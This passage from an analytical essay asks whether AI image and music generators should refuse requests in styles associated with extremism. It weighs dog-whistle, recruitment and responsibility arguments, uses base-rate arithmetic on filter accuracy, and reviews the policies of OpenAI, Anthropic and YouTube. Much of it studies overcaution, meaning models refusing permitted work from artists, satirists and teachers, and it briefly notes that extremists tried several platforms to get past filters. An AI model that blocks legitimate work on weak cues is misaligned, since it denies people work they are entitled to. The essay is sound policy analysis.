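One good reply is that Archer and Matheson's argument is most convincing when an honour fits an existing pattern of excusing the wrong, and such a pattern exists for Hitler. The makers of the cloned speeches present him as a misunderstood leader, and "Hitler the gentle painter" would fit that portrayal. This gives a company a reason to refuse flattering captions and keep his name off its menus. It's a much weaker reason to refuse the landscape, which doesn't improve his reputation until someone attaches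 his name to it.

In *The Art of Immoral Artists*, Liao finds that philosophers largely agree that we should not always separate the artist from the art, and that we should not always turn away from the work of immoral artists. Blocking every request that includes an extremist's name would conflict with the second point, and ignoring names altogether would be hard to reconcile with the first.

### What a name in a prompt is evidence of

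An artist's name is useful shorthand for a distinctive look. Someone designing a rally for the villains of a science fiction film can type "Riefenstahl" and expect low angles, banners and ranks of identical soldiers. A user may therefore include the name without any political motive.

Hitler's pictures are so ordinary that "an amateur Alpine watercolour, about 1910" would produce much the same result as a prompt with his name in it. A user who names him therefore probably has some reason besides technique. That reason could be admiration, but it could also be curiosity, a history lesson, a joke, or a novel in which the Vienna academy accepts him and he never enters politics. So Hitler's name is better evidence of an interest in the person than Riefenstahl's is, but an interest in Hitler is common and mostly innocent.

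An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an amateur mountain watercolour, and 10 of them admire Hitler. Half of the admirers mention his name, which makes 5 people. Only one in 500 of the others does so, which makes about 20. The share of admirers is then 0.1 percent among all the users and 20 percent among those who type the name:

$$\frac{5}{5 + 20} = 0.20$$

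A user who includes the name is 200 times as likely to be an admirer, yet 20 of the 25 people who used it are not admirers. If a company refused all 25, it would disappoint those 20 innocent users to deny 5 admirers a picture of mountains, which they could get by leaving out the name. Removing Hitler's style from the model would achieve no more, for the same reason.

Few people will have heard of an obscure neo-Nazi band unless they follow it, so a larger share of those who name it may be fans. Naming the band is therefore stronger evidence of sympathy than naming Hitler, even though Hitler did far more harm. It is still not proof, as the film composer's request shows.

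"Third Reich poster" is the hardest of the three to interpret. Like "Riefenstahl", it is useful shorthand, and it is also the phrase a historian would use. Admirers of the regime might well choose something more flattering, such as "traditional German poster". A filter that blocked "Third Reich poster" would mainly catch people who use the regime's usual name for innocent reasons.

If a user asks for a watercolour of mountains in Hitler's style, a model can paint it and leave it unsigned. It needn't add a warning about who Hitler was, since anyone who typed his name already knows. If the user then asks for his signature, or for a caption calling him a great man wronged by history, the model can decline that addition and keep the landscape.

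## The arguments for and against refusing

A model that paints the Alpine watercolour but declines to write the flattering caption treats only the praise as harmful. Some people think it should refuse to paint the picture too. They have three main arguments, and their opponents have four. The arguments depend on different facts, and there is now a fair amount of evidence for some of them from TikTok, 4chan and the song generator Suno.

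### Signals to insiders

People who favour refusal often describe suspect styles as dog whistles. Their argument runs:

1. Some styles tell a chosen audience that the maker shares its extremist views, while other people notice nothing.
2. This lets the maker spread the message widely and deny it if challenged.
3. A company should not produce such messages for extremists.
4. So its model should refuse requests for those styles.

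In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones. An overt dog whistle is a coded message that its intended audience consciously recognises. For example, in 2003 President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a platitude, but fundamentalist Christians recognised a phrase about the power of Christ and could infer that Bush was one of them.

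A covert dog whistle works only if the audience doesn't notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from the 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, who attacked a couple in their home while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black. As racially resentful voters saw more of it, they became more likely to favour George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate. The advertisement made people's existing racial attitudes influence their votes without changing the attitudes themselves. This effect began to fade once Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist.

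A visual style could work in either way, but a widely recognised one makes a poor dog whistle. Millions of people have seen Third Reich posters in school textbooks, so a picnic drawn in that style would alert outsiders about as quickly as insiders. An extremist who wanted to go unnoticed would do better with a less recognisable style, such as a soft photograph of a farmhouse.

The second premise is more secure. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that deniability helps manipulative political speech spread more efficiently and seem more acceptable. Even a sound without words can have this advantage. In *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, Geboers and Bösch (2025) studied far-right sounds on TikTok around the German state elections of September 2024. In one popular trend, users played the opening of a song and invited viewers to imagine not knowing what came next. Most versions were harmless, but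 some used the opening of a techno song whose lyrics call for the killing of people of Turkish descent. Viewers heard only the beat, but those who knew the song could supply the words, and some quoted them in the comments.

The TikTok case is the best evidence that wordless music can carry a hateful message. However, the clip came from a particular recording, and insiders knew its next line. Fans of neo-Nazi bands might enjoy a newly generated march and recognise the type, but they would have no words to fill in until somebody attached some. The case therefore supports refusing to copy a known white-power song, as a company might refuse the melody of the *Horst-Wessel-Lied*, but it gives little support for refusing a new tune.

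The argument also assumes an audience. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, ideology and trust*, points out that nobody needs a dog whistle when talking to an in-group, because they can speak plainly there. A user alone with a model isn't addressing a mixed audience either, so the march or the poster signals nothing until the user publishes it. Defenders of refusal can reply that people usually make posters to show them, and that the company may have no later chance to act. That is fair, but the model then has to guess who the audience will be, while a social network has data on who views a post.

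Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* offers a standard for such guesses. It discusses insinuation, in which a speaker says something innocuous to convey something risky, then claims to have been "just saying" the innocuous part. Henry II supposedly asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest, then denied that he had wanted Thomas Becket killed. Camp argues that we can hold speakers to an unstated message, whatever they say they intended, if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. This test is useful for a model because a model can't inspect anyone's intentions. The poster picnic would not meet the standard, since the picture could reasonably be a parody or a film prop. The same picture with a caption about keeping the nation's blood pure probably would meet it, unless the user had explained that it was for a film.

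Saul also recognises unintentional dog whistles, so a picture's style could send a harmful signal even if the model intends nothing and the user merely likes bold posters. Television reporters, for example, unintentionally spread the effect of the Horton advertisement by replaying it in stories about negative campaigning. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, notes that it seems possible to dog-whistle just by uttering certain expressions. A company that cares about effects can't ignore accidental signals, but it still has to ask how many harmless pictures it would refuse in order to prevent one such signal.

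### Attraction and recruitment

A different worry is that the style itself draws people in:

1. Music and pictures in styles that extremists favour make audiences more receptive to extremism.
2. Generators let extremists produce much more of this work, and produce it better.
3. If models refused these styles, extremists would win fewer recruits.
4. So models should refuse them.

The second premise has good support. Lopes found thousands of posts about AI music on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, though he doesn't state how many he analysed or how he chose them. Users traded advice, commented on each other's songs and talked openly about influencing listeners. They made songs in English, German, Portuguese, Arabic and Dutch. Few wrote their own lyrics, because using a chatbot took less effort and usually produced better ones.

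The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found similar songs on 4chan, Telegram and the forum Kiwi Farms. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes about a dozen of them, including one praising the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. It mentions "a vast library" of such songs but gives no count. Suno refused openly violent or hateful prompts, but its checks missed others.

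Pieslak, a professor in New York who studies the culture of extremist movements, doubts that many people were listening to extremist AI music. In *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*, an essay for the online-extremism research network VOX-Pol, he reports finding two threads about AI music on Stormfront, a white-nationalist forum. One was an exchange between two users that lasted a little over two months, and the other involved three users and lasted less than a month. A song on Suno called "maybe hitler was right" had 158 plays.

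Pieslak also doubted that organised groups would adopt such music. Followers of Skrewdriver, the best-known white-power band, value its songs partly because committed people made them, and he thought a machine's song about exercising for Hitler could never mean as much. He had found no AI-generated music in jihadist propaganda, where a group could look illegitimate if it were caught using it. If people are recruited mainly through human connection, as he argued, a generated march with no words and no band behind it would do little to recruit them.

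His estimate of the audience now looks too low. Oltermann and Cole (2024), in *AI-generated parody song about immigrants storms into German Top 50*, report that "Verknallt in einen Talahon", an AI song with ethnic stereotypes that had become a hit by August 2024, had 3.5 million Spotify streams within a month. Down (2025), in *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts*, reports that a Dutch song against a centre for asylum seekers reached first place on Spotify's global viral chart in November 2025. It had over 1.5 million streams and reached number five in a national singles chart before its distributor withdrew it, according to an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Wij zeggen nee, nee, nee, tegen een AZC*. Wieduwilt, in *AI-generated hate songs took 8 of 10 spots*, puts such songs in eight of ten places on the Dutch viral chart. That claim is less secure, because he relies on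 reports from Reddit users, and he adds that Dutch users suspected bots of inflating the numbers.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) revealed that Danny Bones, a rapper who appears in his videos in black gear marked "Mass Deportation Unit", is an AI-generated persona. The far-right party Advance UK had paid his makers to produce its main video for a parliamentary by-election. According to Ette Media's *Borders are opening, prices are soaring*, the fee was £4,000 and Bones has a million followers on Instagram. The case counts against Pieslak's forecast, though a party fighting an election needs authenticity less than an underground neo-Nazi group does.

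State propaganda may be an even larger source. *Saundtrek ruske propagande na striming servisima* (2026), a Serbian news report, describes how the Ukrainian organisation Terrecon examined 3,725 recordings from YouTube, SoundCloud and Suno and found 981 that it considers both AI-generated and pro-Russian. They include ballads, metal and karaoke for children.

These cases don't settle the first premise, because nobody measured whether listeners changed their views. A stream may come from a supporter, a curious teenager or an appalled journalist. Lopes cites earlier research finding that hateful songs strengthen bonds among committed supporters and attract newcomers, but that research concerned songs with a message, and most of the AI-made songs also carry a message in their lyrics.

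The songs also don't share a style. The 4chan users often released the same lyrics as rock, country, pop and classical music, so that listeners could choose the version they liked. The German hit imitates 1960s schlager, a sentimental kind of pop. Bones raps, and *Danny Bones* (Mendez, 2026) traces his sound to international and anti-fascist culture. Propagandists change the style freely and keep the words, though they would have reason to keep the style constant if it were what drew recruits. This evidence supports refusing the cheerful song, but has very little bearing on whether to refuse the wordless march.

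Geboers and Bösch come closest to examining sound apart from words, although most of what they studied was not AI-generated. They collected TikTok posts in August 2024 and checked in October and December which were still online. The first two rows below concern the techno opening described earlier, and the other two concern a song with audible lyrics about killing immigrants.

| Posts | Online in October | Online in December |
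|---|---|---|
| Wordless opening with an ambiguous picture, such as a motorbike or tractor (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless opening with explicit hate in the written text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| Song with hateful lyrics, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Song with hateful lyrics, posts that also had explicit hate in the written text | 65% | 59% |

The 75 percent describes only those 65 posts, though Wieduwilt repeats it as if it described extremist audio on TikTok in general. Geboers and Bösch also couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed a missing post or the user had deleted it. Still, posts seem to have disappeared mainly because of what was written on them, with hateful words that viewers could only hear making little difference.

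A music generator can screen for extremist songs more easily than TikTok can, because the lyrics exist as text before the model generates the audio. Checking that text would cover most of the known extremist songs, whatever their genre.

### The developer's part in the work

Even if a march recruits nobody, a company may not want to have made it. This concern is about responsibility:

1. Someone who makes an important part of a harmful work shares responsibility for the harm, even if another person planned it.
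2. When a user types one line and receives a finished march, the developer's model has made nearly all of it.
3. So the developer shares responsibility for any harm the march does.
4. So the model should refuse to make it.

The second premise is hard to deny. A developer is more like an artist who takes commissions than a paint manufacturer, which can say that it only sold the paint. Saul excuses reporters who replayed the Horton advertisement by comparing them to an amplifier, which isn't responsible for the original sound. That excuse might cover a streaming service that hosts a song, but it doesn't easily cover a developer whose model generates a new one.

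The argument goes wrong in its last step. Suppose a guitarist plays on a record for a neo-Nazi label, knowing whose record it is and free to walk out. If a stranger instead books him for an hour of stamping punk and adds racist vocals a month later, few people would blame him, because he could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer whose model receives a bare request for a march is like the guitarist booked by the stranger. The people who made the Advance UK video are like the guitarist who knew the label, since they knew which party was paying. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Your inside scoop on the week’s biggest stories*, they have since described Danny Bones as "an art project", a description that resembles the "just kidding" defence Camp discusses.

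A critic could answer that the guitarist plays one session, while a developer handles so many requests that it can be sure some of its marches will reach neo-Nazis. But a firm that sells guitars can be just as sure that some of them will too. A developer that foresees misuse in general has a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce it, such as checking titles and lyrics. It has a reason to refuse a particular march when the user mentions a rally, a label or a cause.

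### Style as evidence of purpose

If responsibility depends on what a developer can foresee, a lot turns on how much a style reveals. Opponents of refusal think that it reveals little:

1. A company should refuse a request only when it has good reason to think that the work will serve a forbidden purpose.
2. Most people who ask for a suspect style have a harmless purpose.
3. Many extremists use ordinary styles.
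4. So a suspect style alone is not a good enough reason to refuse.

After an AfD politician appeared on a poster riding a Simson, an East German motorbike, many TikTok users posted pictures of their own bikes, often with far-right sounds. Geboers and Bösch describe a sample of 36 accounts from a related study of one such sound. Three were clearly fascist, while the other 33 were not clearly right-wing. The owners of those 33 had probably copied the sound from other motorbike videos without knowing what it meant to some listeners.

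The third premise also holds up. Most of the fascist accounts that Geboers and Bösch mapped gathered around mainstream hits, including Gigi D'Agostino's club song "L'Amour Toujours". Novara Media's *Revealed* reports that a producer linked to Danny Bones built his career with mainly black British grime and rap artists. The Forward's *Do TikTok's special features help antisemitism and extremism flourish* reports that Jewish users play the folk song "Hava Nagila" to celebrate Jewish life, while antisemites play it to ridicule Jews. A model that inferred a purpose from the tune would either insult the Jewish users by treating them as antisemites or fail to detect the antisemites.

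People in several experiments judged the same lyrics more harshly when the lyrics were labeled as rap, so human intuitions about style are a weak corrective.

Supporters of refusal can instead attack the first premise by arguing that we accept precautions on weak evidence when the possible harm is grave. Airports, for example, screen every passenger although hardly any carry a bomb. But a march can do far less damage than a bomb, and airports let passengers fly once they have been screened. Refusing every request for a march is more like cancelling the flight. A model that followed the airports' example would check the title or ask what the march is for.

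The airport example does show that the amount of evidence needed depends on the request. A company may reasonably want more reassurance before its model clones Hitler's voice than before it generates a landscape. The second premise may also be false for a few requests, such as those that name an obscure neo-Nazi band.

### Who bears the cost of refusals

When a filter does act on weak evidence, its mistakes may not fall evenly:

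1. Satirists, anti-fascist artists, history teachers and members of minorities often use the same styles and symbols as extremists, or others that a cautious filter finds suspect.
2. A filter that reacts to the style will stop their work too.
3. Many of these people belong to groups that the rules exist to protect.
4. So refusing on grounds of style harms some of the people it should help.

One TikTok account in Geboers and Bösch's network, with 21,900 followers, used a far-right song to target fascists. A filter for the song would have blocked that use too. Refusals would affect satirists more than history teachers, because satirists nearly always need new work. Teachers can show pupils an original poster from an archive, which usually teaches more than an imitation. They lose something only when they need a new picture, such as an invented poster for pupils to analyse.

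*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) examined how refusals affect queer artists. The researchers gave 13 queer artists in the United States, including poets, painters, sculptors and textile artists, unlimited use of the language model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks. They logged the artists' prompts, and each week the artists prepared slides about their experiences and discussed them in an online workshop. The artists sent 778 messages to GPT-4 and made 2,092 image requests, of which DALL-E 3's moderation rejected 401, or 19 percent.

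Many complaints were about refusals of nudity or sexual content. One artist wanted a sphinx in the style of the symbolist painter Gustave Moreau, and blamed the repeated refusals on its bare breasts. Another asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and compared the result to the work of a closeted poet from a hundred years ago. GPT-4 refused to make it more explicit. A third artist struggled to make images critical of the police.

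DALL-E 3's style caused problems for artists even when nothing they asked for was forbidden. Its pictures tended to be polished, symmetrical and cheerful. It added butterflies to one artist's tornado. A Native American artist couldn't get anything like Juan Quezada's asymmetrical pots because the model kept filling the empty space with repeated patterns.

Taylor and colleagues checked these impressions by building a statistical model that predicted rejection from the words in a prompt. The word "female" was associated with rejection and "male" with acceptance. The name of Junji Ito, a horror comics artist, was associated with rejection, and Studio Ghibli's with acceptance. They concluded that the moderation favoured some artistic styles over others.

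That may be so, but the word counts can't separate style from content. People who want Ito's style may also want depictions of corpses, and "uzumaki", the title of one of his best-known comics, was associated with acceptance. Ito is also a living artist, so a rule about imitation could have contributed to the refusals.

The 19 percent can't be read as an error rate, because some of the rejected prompts may have broken OpenAI's rules and most of the requests repeated an earlier prompt. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether queer artists met more refusals than other artists would have. Most of the participants seemed more interested in probing or breaking the models than in using them for their art. Their complaints about moderation mainly concerned sex and the police, and none concerned fascist styles. Even so, the workshops are useful evidence of how a rule against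 one kind of material can also block related material. One company obstructed a Moreau sphinx while trying to block pornography, and attempts to block Nazi posters could easily obstruct parodies of them.

The workshops used two models from 2023 that OpenAI has since replaced. Its move away from blanket refusals in 2025 should help with prompts about the police, but its tests that year still found mistaken refusals mainly near the boundary of its rules, where artists like these often work. Its 2025 rule on living artists also made the difference between Ito and Studio Ghibli explicit.

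Defenders of refusal can fairly reply that anyone can claim to be making satire. The German song about a "Talahon", a mocking word for a type of young man usually imagined as Middle Eastern, is officially a parody, but Geboers and Bösch think it helped give the caricature more negative associations. So a company shouldn't accept a request just because the user calls it satire. It can consider whom the joke targets, which is part of the content. A poster mocking a pompous dictator and a song mocking immigrants have different targets, even if their tone is similar.

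### Availability elsewhere

Some opponents of refusal think that it achieves nothing, whoever pays for it:

1. A user whom one model refuses can get much the same work from another model, an old recording or a human artist.
2. So a refusal prevents very little harm.
3. It still costs innocent users something.
4. So refusing does more harm than good.

The first premise has some support. Lopes found that 4chan users often tried several platforms before they got an extremist song. Old recordings of the wordless march are also plentiful, and a few people with a guitar can make a new one.

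But small obstacles can deter people. The same users mostly avoided writing their own lyrics because it was too much effort, so people like them may well give up if every attempt takes longer. Lopes describes automated checks and account bans as significant barriers, although users often overcame them. And if a company has good reason to think that a song will be used to threaten people, the existence of a less careful competitor doesn't make it right to supply the song.

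The availability argument can also support refusing. If an extremist can easily find another generator, so can an illustrator who wanted a poster for a comedy, and a mistaken refusal then does the illustrator little harm. But a committed propagandist will probably keep looking, while someone who wanted a joke picture for a friend's birthday may give up. In that case, a filter for styles would turn away more of the casual, harmless users than of the determined ones. Nobody appears to have measured this, and the effect could differ between the crowded market for image generators and the smaller one for music generators.

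Refusal is only one of several ways to respond. The Dutch song spread through streaming services, and its distributor could withdraw it in a day, but it had already been a hit. OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands* (2025) describes a campaign by the song's opponents to get an inclusive counter-song into the charts, following criticism from activists and the singer Sophie Straat. A generator that refused political songs in popular styles would have helped neither side.

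### Who should decide

The last argument would apply even to a filter that made no mistakes:

1. A few companies supply tools that a great many people use to make pictures and music.
2. When their models refuse a style for political reasons, these companies influence which styles people can use.
3. Users did not choose the companies for this role and have little power to contest their decisions.
4. So the companies should not refuse lawful work because of its style.

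Judging art by its style has an uncomfortable precedent in Nazi Germany. Taylor and colleagues note that Nazi propagandists condemned abstract modern art as "Degenerate Art" and associated the style with Jewishness, communism and homosexuality. A company that refuses to generate a poster because of its style would be making the same kind of inference, from how a picture looks to the politics of the person who wanted it. Refusal is far milder, though, since the company confiscates nothing and the user can still make the poster by hand.

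The argument's weak point is that companies can't avoid influencing style. DALL-E 3's preference for symmetry and butterflies came from training pictures and ratings that somebody chose. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such preferences may be harder to contest than refusals, because they are harder to measure and could enter at many stages of development. A company that never refused a style would still favour some styles over others without telling anyone.

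This reply suggests that openly refusing and giving a reason is better than drawing something else without telling the user. People can argue with a company's published rule against the emblems of banned organisations much more easily than with a classifier that has learned to reject low camera angles. The reply doesn't justify adding political refusals to the influence that companies already have.

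Taylor and colleagues would let users opt in to lighter moderation of sexual or violent material. That suits an artist who wants a bare-breasted sphinx, because the filter mainly protects the person viewing the image. It suits the cheerful song much less well, because the user might gladly consent to hear it, but the minority targeted for expulsion in the lyrics would have no say.

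## Rules for judging a request

A model still needs a written rule for handling the poster picnic, and it must apply that rule within seconds to a request that may be one line long. Several companies publish their rules, which cover hatred and violence in detail but hardly mention style.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. One rule forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". Another forbids hateful content about protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion or disability. Both allow critical, factual or educational treatment of the same material, and neither users nor outside developers can override them.

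OpenAI illustrates the rules with sample requests. A model should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer at the top. But the company already judges a hateful phrase by the text around it. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful, the model should quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, label it as propaganda and explain what it does. Quoting the line with only a date and a remark that the slogan was common counts as a violation.

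The rule on hateful content mentions slurs, insults and demeaning language, and an instrumental has none of these. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore explicitly covers sounds and pictures. The wordless march could still break the rule on extremism, because a march written for a neo-Nazi rally would help the organisers even if the tune expressed no praise. But a model would need to know about the rally to apply that rule.

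In these documents, OpenAI generally uses "style" to mean the tone and format of the model's own answers, which users can change. In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the default against swearing because pirates swear. As with Music Arena's rule on profanity, the genre relaxes a restriction. None of OpenAI's examples for hatred and extremism shows a genre or visual style tightening a restriction.

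The latest version of the Model Spec dates from 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The changes the notes list since October 2025 mostly concern teenagers and unsupported premises. None mentions hatred or extremism, so the October wording is probably still a good guide.

Companies also publish rules for their users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence, and do not mention symbols, genres or artistic styles. They also prohibit political campaigning, so a party could not use OpenAI's tools to make a video like the one for Advance UK without breaking them, whatever the style of the music. Another rule prohibits using a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. This rule fits the cloned Hitler speeches much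 better than a rule about Nazi imagery would.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar *Usage Policy*. It prohibits promoting violent extremism or hateful behaviour, and materially supporting people or organisations associated with them. Its section on hatred doesn't mention symbols or style. The policy separately prohibits humiliating individuals or celebrating their suffering, which would cover the White House cartoon of a crying woman whatever style it was drawn in.

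YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* forbids videos that show the insignia, logos or symbols of such organisations "in order to praise or promote them". YouTube therefore judges a symbol by the purpose of showing it, whereas Meta sorts symbols into groups with different defaults. YouTube also bans anything that a violent extremist organisation has produced, which would include an instrumental that sounds innocent. A music generator could apply this second rule only if it had information about who was asking.

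OpenAI's block on artists' names is a rule about style, but it exists to protect artists. Even this fairly simple rule was hard to apply evenly. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for Studio Ghibli's style, even though OpenAI said it allowed them.

### When the purpose is unclear

Without a specific rule on style, a model has to rely on general instructions about ambiguous requests. OpenAI tells its models to assume the best when a request has both acceptable and unacceptable reasonable interpretations, and never to refuse unless a rule requires it. The poster picnic has several acceptable interpretations, including parody and a film prop, so a model that followed these instructions would draw it.

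In OpenAI's example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user asks for it. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build the bomb, the model should refuse, although the calculation is the same, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Applied to music, this would mean composing a march for someone who gives no purpose and refusing to compose one for a neo-Nazi rally. The comparison slightly understates how much the model would be helping with the march, because anyone can look up the volume of a sphere, while a finished recording saves the user real work.

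OpenAI forbids a model to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so the model may not reply to the first question by asking whether the user intends to build the bomb. The rule appears in a section on illicit behaviour and may not cover propaganda, but there is good reason to extend it, because such questions make honest users justify innocent requests, while dishonest users will lie. OpenAI does encourage questions about what the user wants. "Do you mean an eclipse or the wheel with twelve rays?" is such a question, unlike "Why do you want a black sun?" A model might also ask what a march is for, since a film scene and a parade need different music, but it shouldn't require a good answer before providing the music.

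In September 2025 OpenAI changed the recommended style of refusal to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near the boundary more helpful and transparent. In one example from the October text, a user wants a classified advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that says "No white people". The model partially complies by writing a friendly advertisement without the exclusion and explaining the omission. But in the bomb example, a model breaks the rules if it declines to help with the bomb and then supplies the volume of a one-metre sphere.

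These two examples are hard to reconcile at first, because the user could paste the exclusion back into the advertisement in a few seconds. They seem to differ partly in how much damage the result could do and partly in whether what remains has a decent use. An advertisement for a room is useful without the exclusion, and so is a neon landscape without the emblem. But a recruitment poster can still do most of its job without the slogan. If the user has made the purpose plain, the only effect of leaving out the slogan is that the company didn't write it.

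If local law forces a model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, OpenAI also requires the model to tell the user what kind of material it removed and why. For example, a German version of a product that dropped a swastika from a game scene would have to tell the user. The same practice would have helped Udio users who asked for a particular musician.

Under a different exception, OpenAI lets models translate, summarise or reformat sensitive text that the user supplies, because the user already has it and so the added risk is small. That reason doesn't apply when a user pastes in lyrics demanding an expulsion and asks for a cheerful pop setting, because the tune is what could get those lyrics onto a playlist. This holds even if the user describes the setting as a change of format.

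### Joanne Jang's argument for fewer refusals

When OpenAI released its image generator in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why it would refuse less than earlier systems. She wanted the company to distinguish real-world harm from its employees' discomfort. Without clear guidelines, the earlier model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Those refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. A model that refused to write drill verses but wrote murder ballads would similarly imply that drill itself is offensive.

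Jang also thought that people who write policies tend to underestimate what is lost when a model refuses. They ask whether anyone really needs better memes when the same memes could hurt people, so a small pleasure has to be justified against an imagined disaster. They also rarely consider the pictures and ideas that a refusal prevents, because nobody sees them. She concluded that employees of AI laboratories should not decide what other people may create.

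On hate symbols, Jang acknowledged the painful history of the swastika but rejected a complete ban, since the symbol also appears in educational and cultural settings. OpenAI would keep improving its methods for identifying harmful misuse. The permissive policy therefore depends on accurate filters, because a company whose filter can't distinguish a swastika on a Diwali card from one on a rally banner must either block both or allow both. Jang recognised this dependence when she credited the policy partly to "more precise technical levers".

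Jang is right that a company can't see everything that is lost when it refuses requests, but it also can't see all the harm that follows when it grants them. It never sees the birthday joke it prevented or the extremist poster that ended up on a bedroom wall. Her argument is a reason to refuse less often, but it doesn't show how much less. She also leaves "real-world harm" undefined. A poster that makes Nazi emblems look normal may not injure any particular person, yet German law on symbols exists partly to prevent that effect. Employees who identify "harmful misuse" are also still arbiters, though of fewer pictures. Jang preferred stronger restrictions for users under 18, so she accepted that caution sometimes comes first.

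### Four rules and seven requests

A company could turn all this into a rule in at least four ways:

1. Refuse any request with a name or symbol on a banned list.
2. Refuse on any suspect cue, including a genre or a visual style.
3. Refuse only when several cues point to the same harmful purpose.
4. Weigh the expected harm of the work against its value.

The table shows the result of applying each rule literally, with no other policy in place. The results rest on the assumptions that the banned list includes the neo-Nazi band, Hitler, the Third Reich, the swastika and the black sun, and that "several" means two.

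| Request | Banned list | Any suspect cue | Several cues | Harm against value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordless march | Refuse | Refuse | Produce | Partly: describe the sound without the band's name |
| Poster picnic | Refuse | Refuse | Produce | Partly: ordinary faces and figures |
| Neon landscape | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Partly: an eclipse |
| Drill verse | Produce | Refuse | Refuse | Produce, with invented names |
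| Alpine watercolour | Refuse | Refuse | Produce | Produce, unsigned |
| Diwali card | Refuse | Refuse | Produce | Produce |
| Cheerful song | Produce | Refuse | Produce | Refuse |

The banned list does badly because it blocks the Diwali card and allows the cheerful song. A company could remove the listed item instead of refusing the request, but the Hindu family would then get a card with nothing but lamps. However, users can find out in advance what is on the list, and two moderators will nearly always apply it the same way.

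Refusing on any suspect cue stops the cheerful song, along with everything else.

Requiring several cues before refusing produces more surprising results. A model that strictly counts cues would refuse a verse containing "drill" and "feud" because both words suggest gang violence, but drill songs are often about feuds, so the second word adds very little evidence. The model would also count neon colours and a black sun as two cues, because fashwave combines them, even when the user is thinking of an eclipse. Yet it would allow the cheerful song, because the lyrics are only one cue. A company could easily fix this last fault by keeping its ordinary rule against hateful content and counting cues only for requests that the ordinary rule doesn't settle.

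Weighing harm against value gives the most reasonable results, but it requires a good deal of discretion. Whoever does the weighing can pick estimates that lead to the answer they already wanted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises a related objection to replacing detailed rules with an instruction to be helpful and safe, which is that the model would then make the decisions and the public would have no boundary to debate. OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows the user's situation or what will happen to its output, and that specific rules make similar requests more likely to get similar answers.

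### How often a flag is right

The trouble with acting on one suspect cue is largely arithmetical. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests in some suspect style, and 20 of them are ill-meant. Its detector catches 90 percent of the ill-meant requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 0.90 × 20 = 18 ill-meant requests and refuses 0.05 × 9,980 = 499 harmless ones. The share of its refusals that are right is

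$$\frac{18}{18 + 499} \approx 3.5\%$$

The detector is fairly good, but most of its refusals are wrong because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Even a small percentage of the harmless requests far outnumbers the 18 harmful ones it catches. For half of its refusals to be right while it still catches those 18, it could wrongly flag only 18 of the 9,980 harmless requests, or about 0.2 percent.

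Now suppose the company refuses only when it also finds a second cue, such as a racist slogan in the caption, which is 20 times as likely in ill-meant requests as in harmless ones. If the two cues are independent, the odds that a flagged request is ill-meant rise from 18 to 499 to 20 times that:

$$\frac{18 \times 20}{18 \times 20 + 499} \approx 42\%$$

The second cue might, for example, occur in 60 percent of ill-meant requests and 3 percent of harmless ones. The company would then refuse about 15 harmless requests instead of 499, but it would stop only about 11 of the 20 ill-meant ones. More than half of its refusals would still be mistakes.

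These results depend on how common ill-meant requests are, and no company has published that figure for any style. In the TikTok sample described earlier, 3 of 36 accounts that used one far-right sound were clearly fascist. If ill-meant requests were equally common, at one in twelve, about 62 percent of the requests the same detector flagged on a single cue would be ill-meant. Thirty-six accounts on a video platform are a poor basis for setting a policy on image requests, but the gap between 3.5 and 62 percent is a good reason for a company to measure its own rate of ill-meant requests.

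### Why real cues are not independent

This calculation requires the two cues to be independent among harmless requests and, separately, among ill-meant ones. Harmless requests with the first cue, for example, must be no more likely to have the second than other harmless requests.

Cues are rarely independent in real requests, because one innocent purpose can produce several of them. The designer of a film set in 1930s Berlin wants the poster style, the eagle and the old German lettering for the same scene. Suppose the second cue therefore appears in 30 percent of the harmless requests the detector has already flagged, instead of 3 percent. It is then only twice as common among ill-meant requests as among flagged harmless ones.

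| Refuse on | Ill-meant requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first cue alone | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Both cues, if independent | about 11 | about 15 | 42% |
| Both cues, if often found together in harmless requests | about 11 | about 150 | 7% |

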